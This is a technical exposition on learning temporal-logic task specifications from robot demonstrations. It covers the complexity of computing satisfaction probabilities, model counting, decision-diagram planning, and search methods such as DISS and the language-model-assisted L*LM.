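To score a candidate rule, the observer needs the probability of the demonstrations under the model. The denominator of that probability is a sum over all possible traces, and on a calm grid each additional step multiplies the number of traces by four. The trace-level model requires only one number from this sum, the random satisfaction rate q, while the causal model requires a value for every situation the demonstrator might have faced.

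### From Z to q

In the trace-level model, the traces that violate the rule have a total weight of |A|^τ · (1 − q), and this total makes up a share 1 − p of the partition function. Therefore

Z = |A|^τ · (1 − q) / (1 − p)

In the two-button world with p = 0.9, "always g" gives Z = 8 × 0.875 / 0.1 = 70. Adding the weights gives the same number, since ggg has weight e^λ = 63 and each of the other seven traces has weight 1. For "g at least once", Z is 10.

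If the observer fixes λ instead of p, the formula becomes Z = |A|^τ · (q·e^λ + 1 − q). In both cases q is the only unknown.

### Why finding q is hard

On a calm grid, q is the number of action sequences that satisfy the rule, divided by |A|^τ. Checking one sequence is quick, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Counting the sequences that satisfy the rule is a problem in #P, the class of counting problems in which each proposed solution is easy to check. The hardest problems in the class are #P-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would imply that P = NP.

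Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that computing q is #P-complete in general. A fast method for computing q for every rule could also be used to count the solutions of any propositional formula. Suppose a formula has n variables, the demonstrator sets a different variable to true or false at each of n steps, and the rule is that the final assignment makes the formula true. Then q · 2ⁿ is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

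Temporal logic has the same difficulty. Torfah and Zimmermann (2014), in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, studied infinite traces that consist of a finite beginning and a loop, with a bound on their combined length. Counting the traces that satisfy a formula is #P-complete if the bound is written in unary. If it is written in binary, the problem is as hard as counting the accepting runs of a machine whose only limit is polynomial memory. A bound of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but it allows traces a million steps long.

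These results apply when the input is a short description of the rule and the environment. If the observer already has an explicit list of the states of the monitor and the environment, q is easy to compute. Two histories that end on the same tile with the monitor in the same state have the same prospects, so the observer only needs to keep one probability for each pair of tile and monitor state and update it at every step.

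For example, take the rule "never r twice in a row". Sequences that obey the rule end in either g or r, and after one press there is one of each. Pressing g is always safe, so the next count of sequences ending in g is the sum of the two current counts. Pressing r is safe only after g, so the next count of sequences ending in r is the current count of those ending in g. After three presses the counts are 3 and 2, so 5 of the 8 possible sequences obey the rule. After 20 presses, 17,711 of 1,048,576 do, so q is about 0.017. This takes 19 additions for the updates and one for the total.

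On the 8-by-8 grid, the monitor for the robot's whole task has five states, so there are 320 pairs of grid cell and monitor state. With four actions, two possible outcomes per action and ten steps, the calculation takes at most 25,600 small updates, even though there are about a billion possible sequences of actions and outcomes.

### How large the monitor can become

The difficulty is now the size of the monitor, because a short formula may need a very large one. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives the worst-case bounds for formulas about finite traces. A formula with only past-time operators has a deterministic monitor whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length. A formula with future-time operators such as "next" and "until" can need a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size, even though the two kinds of formula can express the same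 rules.

The second exponential comes from removing nondeterminism. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a trace if at least one of its runs succeeds. A future-time formula has a nondeterministic automaton that is at most exponential in size. A deterministic monitor has to track the set of states that this automaton might be in, and an automaton with m states has 2^m such sets. Determinism matters because it gives each trace exactly one run, so counting runs also counts traces, whereas a nondeterministic automaton can accept the same trace through several runs and the trace would be counted several times.

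Past-time rules can also need large monitors. Let Y a mean that a held one step ago, and write Y¹⁰ for ten of these operators in a row. The formula

H(Y¹⁰ true ⇒ (g ⇔ Y¹⁰ g))

has 26 symbols. It requires every press from the eleventh onwards to match the press ten steps earlier, so in a 20-step episode the second half must repeat the first. After ten steps the monitor has to remember all ten presses, which takes 1,024 states. Each further step in the half-episode doubles that number.

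Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, cite evidence that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice, although building the automaton is still the bottleneck when a program constructs a controller from a formula. *DeepDFA* (2026) likewise describes the automata as often quite small. Zhu and colleagues also built automata for reversed formulas, which are equivalent to past-time formulas and so have the better worst-case guarantee. On their benchmarks, these automata were often as large as the originals or larger, so the theoretical advantage of past-time operators made little practical difference.

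An observer who generates candidate formulas by machine can't assume that they resemble formulas written by people, but can keep them small by restricting the grammar. Each of the 930 candidates in the drying experiment has at most three temporal operators. Its monitor remembers one bit per operator, so it needs at most eight states.

### Estimating q by sampling

The simplest way to estimate q is to simulate random action and count how often it satisfies the rule. This needs no explicit monitor table, only a way to check each episode. In n independent episodes, the number of successes has mean nq and standard deviation √(nq(1 − q)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error, √((1 − q)/(nq)). To bring it down to r, the observer needs

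n = (1 − q) / (r²q)

| Random satisfaction rate q | Episodes needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 |
| 0.0000048 (a list of five ten-step paths) | about 21 million |

The highest-scoring rules have a low q, so they are also the hardest to estimate. For each additional nat a rule scores per successful demonstration, its q is smaller by a factor of e, and estimating it takes about e times as many episodes.

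A 10 per cent error in q changes the score by roughly 0.1 nats per successful demonstration. This adds up to half a nat over five demonstrations, which will seldom alter the ranking, but to ten nats over a hundred. To keep the total error at half a nat for a hundred demonstrations, the observer would have to reduce the relative error in q to 0.5 per cent, which takes 400 million episodes when q = 0.0001. More demonstrations therefore make the inference more reliable only if the estimate of q also improves.

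A small sample can also give a very inaccurate estimate of q. If q is 0.0001 and the observer runs 10,000 episodes, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them satisfies the rule. The estimate of q is then zero, and the rule's score is infinite if any demonstration satisfies it. Even when no estimate is zero, an observer who compares many candidate rules will tend to choose one whose q was underestimated by chance.

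The observer can reduce the computation by testing every candidate rule on the same batch of episodes, because random actions don't depend on the rule. A million ten-step episodes and 930 candidates still require 9.3 billion monitor steps. In the drying experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used sampling only for an initial coarse estimate of q, then computed the exact value with a binary decision diagram. Each query took 0.4 seconds on average.

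### Turning probability into counting

*A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Rabe and Seshia, 2019) shows how to solve the whole problem with a model counter, a program that counts the inputs for which a logical circuit outputs 1. If each of a circuit's n input bits is a fair coin flip, the probability that the circuit outputs 1 is the number of such inputs divided by 2ⁿ. For instance, if a circuit with ten input bits checks only that two particular bits are 1, the other eight are free, so the count is 2⁸ = 256 and the probability is 256/2¹⁰ = 1/4.

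When the number of actions is a power of two, a random demonstrator's actions are equivalent to fair coin flips. With four directions, two flips choose each move. Wind requires biased coins, which the circuit makes out of fair ones. For example, five flips form a number from 0 to 31, and the circuit can treat 0 as a slip, which gives a slip probability of 1/32. No fixed number of fair flips gives a probability of exactly 1/3, so the circuit draws a number from 0 to 3 with two flips, treats 0 as success and marks 3 as invalid. The observer then divides the number of valid successes by the number of valid inputs.

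To handle time, the guide represents the environment and the monitor as circuits whose outputs at one step include the state for the next. Connecting τ copies of these circuits in sequence gives one large circuit that takes every action and coin flip of an episode as input and outputs whether the episode satisfies the rule. Software that searches for design errors often uses the same technique, but counting requires more care because a model counter counts a run once for each way the encoding represents it. Such duplicates do no harm when an engineer needs only one faulty run.

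For a past-time formula, this circuit is small even when the list of monitor states is long. Aminof and colleagues note that it can be built in time proportional to the formula's length. The counter may still take exponential time, as expected from the #P-completeness result.

Exact model counters save work by splitting a formula into parts that share no variables and multiplying their counts. Approximate counters use random parity constraints, such as "an even number of bits 2, 5 and 9 are 1". Each constraint removes about half of the solutions, so the program adds constraints until few enough remain for a satisfiability solver to list. If 30 solutions remain after 12 constraints, the estimate is 30 × 2¹² = 122,880. The relative error of this method doesn't depend on how rare the solutions are, which is an advantage over simulation. However, each call to the solver can take exponential time.

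The guide gives one comparison, which it describes as anecdotal. A drunken sailor starts in the middle of an 11-plank pier and at each step moves forward with probability 2/6, moves back with probability 1/6 or stays put. The middle plank breaks if he is on it more than three times. The probability that it breaks within ten steps is 25,398,396/6¹⁰, or about 0.42. A binary decision diagram took about a minute to produce the answer, and the approximate counter ApproxMC3 took about a second. But this problem is easy with an explicit monitor, which needs only four states. That gives 44 pairs of plank and monitor state, so ten steps with three possible moves take at most 1,320 multiplications. The timings are therefore weak evidence about which method is better on problems where the explicit table is too large.

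An observer with a future-time formula can also try to avoid building a deterministic monitor by estimating how many sequences of length n a nondeterministic automaton with m states accepts. Exact counting is again #P-hard. *#NFA admits an FPRAS* (2019) gave the first polynomial-time method that comes within a chosen relative error ε of the true count with high probability, but its running time grew as n¹⁷m¹⁷/ε¹⁴. *Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA* (Meel and de Colnet, 2025) reduced this to n²m³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten steps, 100 states and a 10 per cent error, the two expressions come to about 10⁶⁵ and 10¹⁰, and the expression for the best method published between them comes to about 10¹⁸.

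The newest of these bounds makes the approach conceivable for small automata, but when a small deterministic monitor exists, the bound is still far above the computation an explicit table needs. The bounds also assume a small alphabet, whereas a temporal formula over k yes-or-no properties has an alphabet of 2^k symbols. *Approximate Counting for Symbolic Automata* (2026) addresses this problem by studying automata whose transitions carry logical conditions instead of single symbols.

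### Why q is not enough for the causal model

In the causal model, V(start), the value of V at the start of the episode, takes the place of ln Z. The two are equal on a grid without chance events, but once there are chance events, q no longer determines V(start).

In the earlier example of a choice between a safe and a risky action, V(start) = ln(e^4.5 + e^0.5) ≈ 4.52 at λ = 5. If both actions instead succeeded with probability 0.5, V(start) would be ln(2e^2.5) ≈ 3.19. Choosing actions uniformly at random succeeds half the time in both cases, so the trace-level model gives both the same Z. The causal model gives them different values because the demonstrator's choice of action affects its chance of success only in the first case.

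The observer therefore has to run the soft Bellman recursion through every situation that can arise. The simplest form of the recursion uses a tree that branches at each step on the action and on the chance outcome. If Aₑ is the set of chance outcomes, the tree has (|A|·|Aₑ|)^τ leaves over τ steps. With four actions, two outcomes and ten steps, that is 8¹⁰, or 1,073,741,824. When the observer fixes p and searches for λ, it must also go through the tree again for each value it tries.

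### Compressing the tree

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid building the full tree by representing it as a binary decision diagram, a graph that encodes a yes-or-no function of bits. Each internal node tests one bit and has a branch for each value, and every path ends at a leaf marked 0 or 1.

The bits come from the same coin-flip encoding as before. Each step takes seven bits, two for the action and five for a slip probability of 1/32, so a ten-step episode takes 70. The diagram has to test the bits in the order the demonstrator learns them, so earlier steps come first, and within a step the action comes before the wind. If the diagram tested the wind first, the modelled demonstrator would choose its action already knowing whether it would slip.

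Splitting an action into two bits leaves the recursion unchanged. If the action's four options have values a, b, c and d, their log-sum-exp is the same whether one combines all four at once or combines a with b, c with d, and then the two results. The same is true of averages over fair coin flips.

Two operations then shrink the tree. The program merges nodes that lead to identical graphs, as when two routes bring the robot to the same tile at the same time with the monitor in the same state. It also removes any node whose two branches lead to the same place, because the bit that node tests makes no difference. Once the robot has touched lava, no later move can satisfy the specification, so a single branch leads straight to the leaf marked 0.

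For the specification "never r twice in a row" and three presses, the full tree has seven tests and eight leaves, while the diagram has four tests and two leaves. To find q, the observer assigns the values 0 and 1 to the leaves, then assigns each node the average of its two branches. The node for the first press has the value (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 5/8. The computation time is proportional to the number of nodes in the diagram. Leaving out the removed nodes doesn't change the result, because each would have averaged two equal values.

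In the causal model, removed nodes need a correction if they test action bits, but not if they test coin flips. The log-sum-exp of two equal values α is α + ln 2, so a branch that skips k action bits must add k · ln 2. If the robot touches lava on its fourth move of ten, it has six moves left, encoded in 12 bits, and the correct value of V is 12 ln 2 ≈ 8.32, the logarithm of the 4,096 ways it could still move.

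Without the correction, the model would favour branches that stay undecided for longer. Under "g at least once", a first press of g satisfies the specification, while a first press of r leaves two more choices. At λ = 0 the demonstrator should press each button half the time, but a calculation that ignores the skipped bits has it press g first only a quarter of the time. Vazquez-Chanlatte nevertheless found that leaving out the correction made no qualitative difference to his later experiments, and he suggests omitting it where that simplifies the program. This need not hold in general, since fifteen skipped bits amount to 10.4 nats, more than the reward for success at the λ = 10 he used.

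The last step is to convert each demonstration from a list of tiles into the coin flips that the diagram takes as input. For each step, a satisfiability solver looks for flips that would have taken the robot from one observed tile to the next, given its action. Many sets of flips may fit, because 31 of the 32 combinations mean "no slip", but any of them will do, since they all lead to the same tile and therefore to the same node. In the worst case, the solver tries 2^c combinations at each step, where c is the number of flips per step. For six demonstrations of ten steps with five flips per step, that is at most 1,920 checks. The likelihood is then the product of the choice probabilities along the resulting path, with a factor of 1/2 for each skipped action bit.

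The diagram doesn't depend on λ, so the observer builds it once for each candidate and reuses it for every value of λ in the search.

### How large the diagram can be

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the number of nodes is at most

τ · (log₂|A| + c) · 2^c · |A| · |S| · |S_φ|

where S_φ is the set of monitor states. The first two factors give the number of bits in an episode. The others limit how many different nodes can test the same bit, since everything relevant about the past fits into the current tile, the monitor's state, and whatever part of the current action and coin flips the diagram has already read.

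The bound is linear in the horizon only if the monitor stays the same size as episodes get longer. The drying rule's monitor does, but the monitor for the rule that the second half must repeat the first grows exponentially with the horizon. The bound also assumes that c coin flips describe the environment's chance events accurately enough, and each additional flip more than doubles the bound. It applies only to the size of the finished diagram. Building the diagram also takes polynomial time under the same assumptions, but the polynomial has a higher degree.

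The required order of the bits can greatly affect the size of the diagram. For the repetition rule with 20 presses, a diagram that tests the presses in order needs 3,069 tests. If it could test the first press, then the eleventh, then the second, then the twelfth and so on, it would need only 30. An observer who wants only q may use any order, because all the bits are then coin flips, but the causal model fixes the order.

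Compression also depends on regularity in the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that almost all functions of n bits have unmanageably large diagrams, because there are far more functions than small diagrams. He also notes that anyone with a finished diagram can tell immediately whether the rule can be satisfied. Since that question is NP-complete, building the diagram must sometimes take very long, even for a short formula, unless P = NP.

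### The measured sizes

In the windy-grid experiment with six demonstrations, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared their diagrams with an explicit table with one entry for every combination of time step, tile, action and monitor state. Ten steps, 64 tiles and four actions give 2,560 entries per monitor state. The last column shows this figure multiplied by the number of states in the smallest monitor for each rule.

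| Specification | Nodes | Build time | Explicit table |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0.48 s | 2,560 |
| avoid lava | 1,797 | 1.5 s | 5,120 |
| recharge | 1,628 | 1.2 s | 5,120 |
| don't recharge while wet | 850 | 1.6 s | 7,680 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 1.9 s | 7,680 |
| avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 s | 7,680 |
| recharge and don't recharge while wet | 1,842 | 2 s | 12,800 |
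| all three | 577 | 1.6 s | 12,800 |

Except for the rule "true", the diagrams are between 3 and 22 times smaller than the tables. They are also far below the theoretical bound, which is about 2.9 million nodes for the full task. A longer rule can have a smaller diagram, as with "avoid lava and recharge", whose diagram has fewer nodes than that of either part, probably because more of its histories end in certain failure and can be merged.

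These numbers show that the diagrams are compact, but not that they save time. A computer can fill a table of 12,800 entries in a fraction of a second, whereas the diagram for the full task took 1.6 seconds to build. Even the single-node diagram for "true" took 0.48 seconds, so much of the measured time may be overhead. The size comparison also overstates the diagrams' advantage, because a programmer wouldn't store entries for a monitor state in which the rule is already broken. Without those entries, the table for "avoid lava" has 2,560 entries, and the diagram has 1,797 nodes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge that their bound is unsurprising in hindsight, since anyone who has the monitor could run the recursion on the explicit product.

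The diagrams would be more useful in environments too large for a table. For a map with 10,000 tiles and episodes of 1,000 steps, a table needs 40 million entries per monitor state, which an ordinary computer can hold. But five movable objects with 64 possible positions each have about a billion joint arrangements, and a table with an entry for every arrangement, action and time step soon becomes impractical. A diagram might be much smaller if the rule concerned only one or two of the objects, but the experiment used a single grid and one horizon, so we can't tell from it how well this would work.

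Some evidence comes from outside specification inference. Vazquez-Chanlatte reports that later researchers used the same encoding to compute probabilities in Markov chains over a fixed horizon, and that it noticeably outperformed leading tools on several standard benchmarks. Those problems resemble the calculation of q, but they involve no choices by a demonstrator, so they don't test the causal recursion.

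### Planning without an exact calculation

When neither a table nor a diagram is small enough, the observer has to approximate the policy. In his 2022 thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte left this to future work and suggested neural networks or Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating selected continuations. Both could also help when the observer has a simulator but no explicit transition probabilities.

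Learning such a policy from experience runs into the same problem as sampling q. If q is 0.0001, a learner that starts by acting at random succeeds on average once in 10,000 episodes, and until its first success it receives no information about which actions help. Vazquez-Chanlatte proposes training a single policy on many specifications at once and using hindsight experience replay, which relabels an episode that failed its intended task with a task it happened to satisfy. A robot that missed the charger but dried itself on a brown tile would provide a successful example of drying off.

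An approximate policy also introduces errors into the score. The observer subtracts V(start) once per demonstration, so an error of 0.1 nats in V(start) grows to 0.5 nats over five demonstrations and 10 nats over a hundred. An error shared by every candidate would not affect the ranking, but a learner has fewer successes to learn from under strict rules than under easy ones, so its estimates are likely to be worst for the candidates with the lowest q.

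## Searching for the best specification

Building the decision diagram for one candidate on the windy grid took a second or two, so an observer could score about two thousand candidates in an hour. That is enough for a small grammar but not for finite automata. A five-state automaton that reads four colours has 20 transitions, each with five possible targets, and 2⁵ possible sets of accepting states, which makes 5²⁰ × 2⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, automata. More than 10¹⁴ remain after merging those that differ only in the names of their states, so the observer has to choose which candidates to score.

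### Why gradients do not apply directly

In inverse reinforcement learning, the objective is a list of numerical weights, and a small change in a weight causes a small change in the likelihood. The gradient gives the likelihood's rate of change for each weight, so a program can use it to improve a poor reward step by step. Formulas and automata have no such weights. No operator lies partway between "historically" and "once", and a transition can't be moved gradually from one state to another. In the two-button world, replacing "historically g" with "once g" raises q from 1/8 to 7/8 in a single step.

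Earlier methods therefore tried candidates in order, or changed formulas at random and kept the better ones, as Kasenberg and Scheutz did with their genetic algorithm. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that the observer also doesn't know in advance how much memory the task needs. An automaton with even one state too few can't express the rule, whatever its transitions.

### Ordering the candidates by implication

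The first search method for this likelihood appeared in 2018, together with the trace-level model. It relies on the nested-rule result that if the same demonstrations satisfy two nested rules, the narrower one scores at least as high. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange the candidate rules in a graph with "false" at the bottom and "true" at the top. An arrow runs from one rule to another if the first implies the second, and the graph omits arrows that follow from a chain of others. Moving up an arrow can only add traces that satisfy the rule, so N, the number of demonstrations that satisfy it, never falls.

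The search starts at "false" and works upwards. At each rule it counts N, which takes little computation. If just as many demonstrations satisfy an immediate predecessor, the search skips the rule. Otherwise it computes q, which takes much more computation, and records the rule if its score is the best so far. The table shows the search on seven rules in the two-button world, with ggg and ggr as the demonstrations and p set to the observed rate.

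| Rule | Immediate predecessors | N | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | none | 0 | 0 (starting value) |
| always g | false | 1 | 0.8 |
| starts with gg | always g | 2 | 2.8 |
| ends with g | always g | 1 | skipped |
| starts with g | starts with gg | 2 | skipped |
| g at least once | starts with g; ends with g | 2 | skipped |
| true | g at least once | 2 | skipped |

Skipping these rules does not lower the best score the search finds. A skipped rule φ has a narrower predecessor φ′ with the same N. Every demonstration that satisfies φ′ also satisfies φ, so equal counts mean that the same demonstrations satisfy both. By the nested-rule result, φ′ scores at least as high as φ. If the search skipped φ′ too, the same argument applies to φ′ and its own predecessor. Repeating this step always leads to a rule for which the search computed q, and that rule scores at least as high as φ.

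If the candidates form a single chain, the search can be even shorter. With m demonstrations, N takes at most m + 1 values, and a binary search finds the first rule at each value. For a chain of 1,000 rules and five demonstrations, the search computes N about 60 times and q at most six times.

A missing arrow only adds a few computations. However, the argument holds only for the trace-level score with equal priors. In the causal model, a narrower rule can score lower than a wider one, as in the ledge example, so the search might skip the best rule. A prior that favours short rules causes the same problem, because a skipped rule may be shorter than its predecessor.

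### The experiment with 930 candidates

This search found the drying rule from five demonstrations. It computed q for 172 of the 930 candidates, or about 18 per cent, and took about 95 seconds. Each computation took 0.4 seconds on average, so the 172 computations took about 70 of the 95 seconds. Computing q for all 930 candidates would have taken a little over six minutes, so the ordering saved about five minutes.

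To build the graph, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues converted the candidate formulas into Boolean formulas and used a satisfiability solver to find which ones imply which. There are 863,970 ordered pairs of candidates, but standard identities of temporal logic would have settled most of the implications. They don't report how long this step took. They say it could be slow but is easy to run in parallel, and the graph stays valid on other maps with the same colours.

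The setup also made the observer's task easier. The grammar contained the correct specification, the sensors reported exactly the four colours that matter, and the program combined every candidate with the known rule about recharging and avoiding lava. That left 930 candidates, so fewer than ten bits are enough to specify one. The search cannot consider specifications outside such a list, because it needs the whole graph of candidates before it starts.

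### From demonstrations to labelled examples

Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS; 2021, revised 2023) searches without a fixed list of candidate specifications. It builds on the older problem of finding the smallest automaton that accepts one set of sequences and rejects another, for which good software exists. Demonstrations don't come labelled as sequences to accept or reject, so DISS makes up labelled examples and revises them until the resulting automaton explains the demonstrations well.

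It measures success by an energy, which it tries to minimise:

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · h(φ)

Here size(φ) is the length of the automaton's description, and h(φ) is the surprise, the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' probability under the causal model. Minimising U is the same as maximising the posterior probability under the exponential size prior. The paper sets the weight θ to 1, while the weaker prior in Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis corresponds to θ = 50.

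Each iteration has five steps:

1. A satisfiability solver lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with the current labelled examples, and the program draws one at random, favouring small ones. At first there are no examples.
2. The planner based on decision diagrams computes how a demonstrator pursuing this automaton's rule would behave, and how surprising the demonstrations are.
3. The program looks for the point in the demonstrations where a change in the value of the alternatives would reduce the surprise most.
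4. It draws a trace that leaves the demonstrations at that point and reverses its label, from good to bad or from bad to good.
5. It keeps or discards the candidate according to its energy. If it keeps the candidate, it adds the new label to the examples for the next round.

### The value of the paths not taken

The third step uses a gradient, although not with respect to the automaton. Consider a point i where the demonstrator chose action a. The probability of that choice depends on the other actions only through one number,

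Wᵢ = ln Σ exp Q(b), summed over the actions b that the demonstrator did not take

because the causal model gives a the probability e^Q(a) / (e^Q(a) + e^Wᵢ). At a chance event, the corresponding number is the average value of the outcomes that did not occur. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call these numbers pivot values, and a pivot is a point where a trace can leave the demonstrations. Together the pivot values determine the probability of every demonstrated choice. The surprise is a smooth function of them and therefore has a gradient.

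The gradient has a simple form. Suppose that a demonstrated choice leads from point i to point j. Its contribution to the derivative of the surprise with respect to the pivot value at k is

pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ

where pₓₖ is the probability that the modelled demonstrator, starting at x, follows the demonstrations as far as k and leaves them there. If k is the point of choice itself, pⱼₖ is zero and the contribution is positive. Making the alternatives worse would then make the demonstrator's choice look better. If k comes later, the contribution is negative or zero, because the demonstrator is more likely to reach k after making the choice than before it. Raising the value at k would make the choice look less risky. The program adds up the contributions of all the demonstrated choices, and the sign of the total at each point determines which way to change a label there.

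If the total is positive, DISS draws a trace that diverges from the demonstrations at that point and satisfies the current candidate, then labels it bad. If the total is negative, it draws a trace that violates the candidate and labels it good. In both cases, it draws the trace from the modelled demonstrator's policy, because the traces this policy often produces affect the surprise most.

### The shortcut not taken

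In the demonstration with the detour, the wet robot goes to a brown tile although a direct route to the charger is open. If the current candidate is "avoid lava and recharge" and the horizon is 15 steps, the gradient is positive and largest where the robot turns away from the direct route. DISS therefore samples a trace that takes the direct route and labels it bad.

In a simplified example, the shortcut has a value of 10 under the current candidate and the detour has a value of 8, because the detour leaves less time to recover from slips. The model gives the detour a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12, which is a surprise of 2.1 nats. The derivative of this surprise with respect to the shortcut's value is 0.88. If a new rule made the shortcut a failure and reduced its value to zero, the detour's surprise would fall below 0.001 nats.

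The automaton reads only colours, so the new label applies to every route with the same colour sequence. If "blue, yellow" is bad but "yellow" and "blue, brown, yellow" are good, the automaton has to track whether the robot is wet, and the drying rule is one of the simplest ways to do so. The search thus finds what the automaton has to track, which the observer did not know in advance.

The next automaton may differ from the last on many traces besides the relabelled one, so there is no guarantee that its energy will be lower. DISS handles this by simulated annealing, a method that accepts every improvement and sometimes accepts a setback to avoid getting stuck. It accepts a rise of ΔU with probability e^(−ΔU/T), where the "temperature" T starts at about 100 and falls to 1 over 100 iterations. A rise of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of acceptance at the beginning and about one in 500 million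 at the end. Every ten iterations, the search also returns to one of the best sets of examples found so far. (The printed pseudo-code reverses the preference for steep gradients and the acceptance test, but the text describes both correctly.)

### Two experiments with automata

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the grid where wind pushes the robot down. In the first, monolithic experiment, the observer saw two complete demonstrations, one that went straight to a charger and one with the detour. Any automaton over the four colours was a candidate. In the second, incremental experiment, the observer saw only the demonstration with the detour, which stopped before the robot reached a charger. The candidates were the automata that require recharging and avoiding lava. The rationality λ was 10 in both experiments, and setting the competence as close as possible to 0.8 instead gave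 nearly the same results.

They compared DISS with two simpler searches. One enumerated automata in order of size, optionally including only those that accept the demonstrations. The other was DISS with pivots chosen uniformly at random. It still used the sign of the gradient to decide labels, so this comparison tests only the benefit of choosing the pivot well.

In both experiments, DISS found automata with lower energy in fewer iterations than either alternative, and it found more automata with low energy. The incremental experiment took fewer than six iterations to reach a probable automaton. In the monolithic one, the energy dropped sharply at about iteration 15, when the search discovered that touching lava leads to permanent failure. The running times were:

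| Experiment | DISS | Random pivots | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| monolithic | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| incremental | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

These times are weaker evidence than the iteration counts. Planning for each new automaton took most of the time, and DISS often returned to automata it had already planned for, which was quick. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that this would favour DISS in a comparison by time. In the comparison by iterations, the enumeration examined many more different automata than DISS and still did worse. The two alternatives are substitutes for earlier methods, which search formulas in particular languages and don't apply directly to automata. Both experiments also use the same task on the same map.

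Neither of the best automata exactly matches the true rule. Both require the robot to visit a drying tile between water and a charger, and the one from the monolithic experiment also treats lava as fatal. They differ from the true rule mainly in which sequences they accept after the robot has reached a certain tile. On this map and with 15 steps, little that happens after that point can affect the result, so many of the alternative automata have exactly the same energy. These demonstrations cannot distinguish between them, so more searching would not have helped.

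### When two actions do the same thing

DISS assumes that no two actions available at the same point are interchangeable. This assumption often fails on a grid with walls. If a blocked move leaves the robot where it is, "up" and "left" have the same effect in the top left corner. The model must assign the two moves equal probability, so a demonstrator's choice of "left" there has a surprisal of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, under any specification.

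This surprise appears removable because the gradient is computed as if the value of "up" could fall while the value of "left" stayed the same. DISS then labels a trace through "up" as bad, even though it may show the same colours as the demonstration. The error is worst when the last action of a successful demonstration has a duplicate, because DISS is then likely to label the demonstration itself as bad. A later iteration can reverse the label, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that such errors can seriously slow the search.

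The proposed repair begins by treating all actions at each point of the demonstrations as equivalent. No trace can then leave the demonstrations, so there is nothing to relabel. As soon as a candidate gives two actions different values, the program separates them for the rest of the search. Under "recharge", for instance, a step towards the charger has a higher value than a step away from it. "Up" and "left" in the corner, however, have equal values under every rule about colours. The same procedure handles duplicate states. The procedure requires a list of the states and actions that can follow each point, and the paper presents no experiment with it.

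### Several small automata instead of one

DISS works with any program that learns from labelled examples, so users can replace the part that proposes automata. In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) have that part propose several small automata, and a sequence satisfies the specification only if all of them accept it. Every automaton must accept all the good examples, and for each bad example, at least one must reject it.

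"Smallest" is ambiguous when there are several automata. For example, a pair with three states each is neither smaller nor larger than a pair with two and four. The program therefore tries combinations of sizes in increasing order and returns every solution in which no automaton can be made smaller without making another larger. This is slower than finding a single automaton. Within ten minutes, it could handle up to 60 examples for four automata over two symbols, and up to 190 for two automata over four symbols.

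Because DISS needed fewer than 60 labelled examples on the windy grid, the new version took about as long as the old one despite the extra work. It found three automata that together express the task exactly. The single automaton from the earlier experiment had permitted an order of visits that the task forbids.

This improvement came from the prior, since the demonstrations and the demonstrator model were the same. Under the size formula of Lauffer and colleagues, separate automata for "avoid lava", "recharge" and the drying rule take about 34 nats together, after a reduction for information they share. The single five-state automaton for the whole task has 11 transitions that change its state and takes about 64 nats. An automaton that ignores water after the first recharge needs only four states and about 40 nats. If the search is limited to single automata, the prior therefore favors this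 incomplete version, and demonstrations that end at a charger provide no evidence against it.

The benefit depends on the task being a list of separate requirements. For a task that offers alternatives, such as "recharge or return to base", the same encoding could favour the wrong rules. Later work has focused on the learning program rather than the demonstrator model. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) looks for decompositions with fewer total states, but it uses labelled examples and defines no likelihood for demonstrations.

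### Adding answers from a language model

People can often describe part of a task in words, and *L∗LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025) uses such descriptions to guide the search. It gives a language model the description and asks it whether particular colour sequences would be acceptable. The name comes from L∗, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton by asking a teacher such questions.

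In their preferred version, a satisfiability solver instead finds two of the smallest automata that agree with the labels so far, and the program asks about a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. If they disagree about "blue, brown, yellow", for example, the label eliminates one of them. The language model may reason in text first but has to finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and "unsure" adds no label. The program stores every answer and never asks about a sequence whose label it already has, so the automaton always agrees with the known examples.

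The demonstration likelihood supplies labels that the description can't, because the language model has no information about the map or the wind. If the user forgets to mention drying off, the robot's detour is still evidence that the direct route is bad. The likelihood also helps to rank the finished automata, since L∗LM returns the one with the lowest energy. The language model's answers affect which automata the search evaluates, but not their energy. A wrong answer can therefore waste an iteration, but it leads to a wrong result only if the demonstrations fit the wrong automaton well.

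Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested L∗LM on the windy grid with two demonstrations and the language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They allowed up to 32 questions per iteration and either gave the full description or left out the drying rule. Without questions, the method is the original DISS, and no run reached an energy as low as the true automaton's before the iteration limit, even though DISS had beaten its alternatives in earlier experiments on the same task. More questions generally led to lower energy, and many runs found exactly the right automaton.

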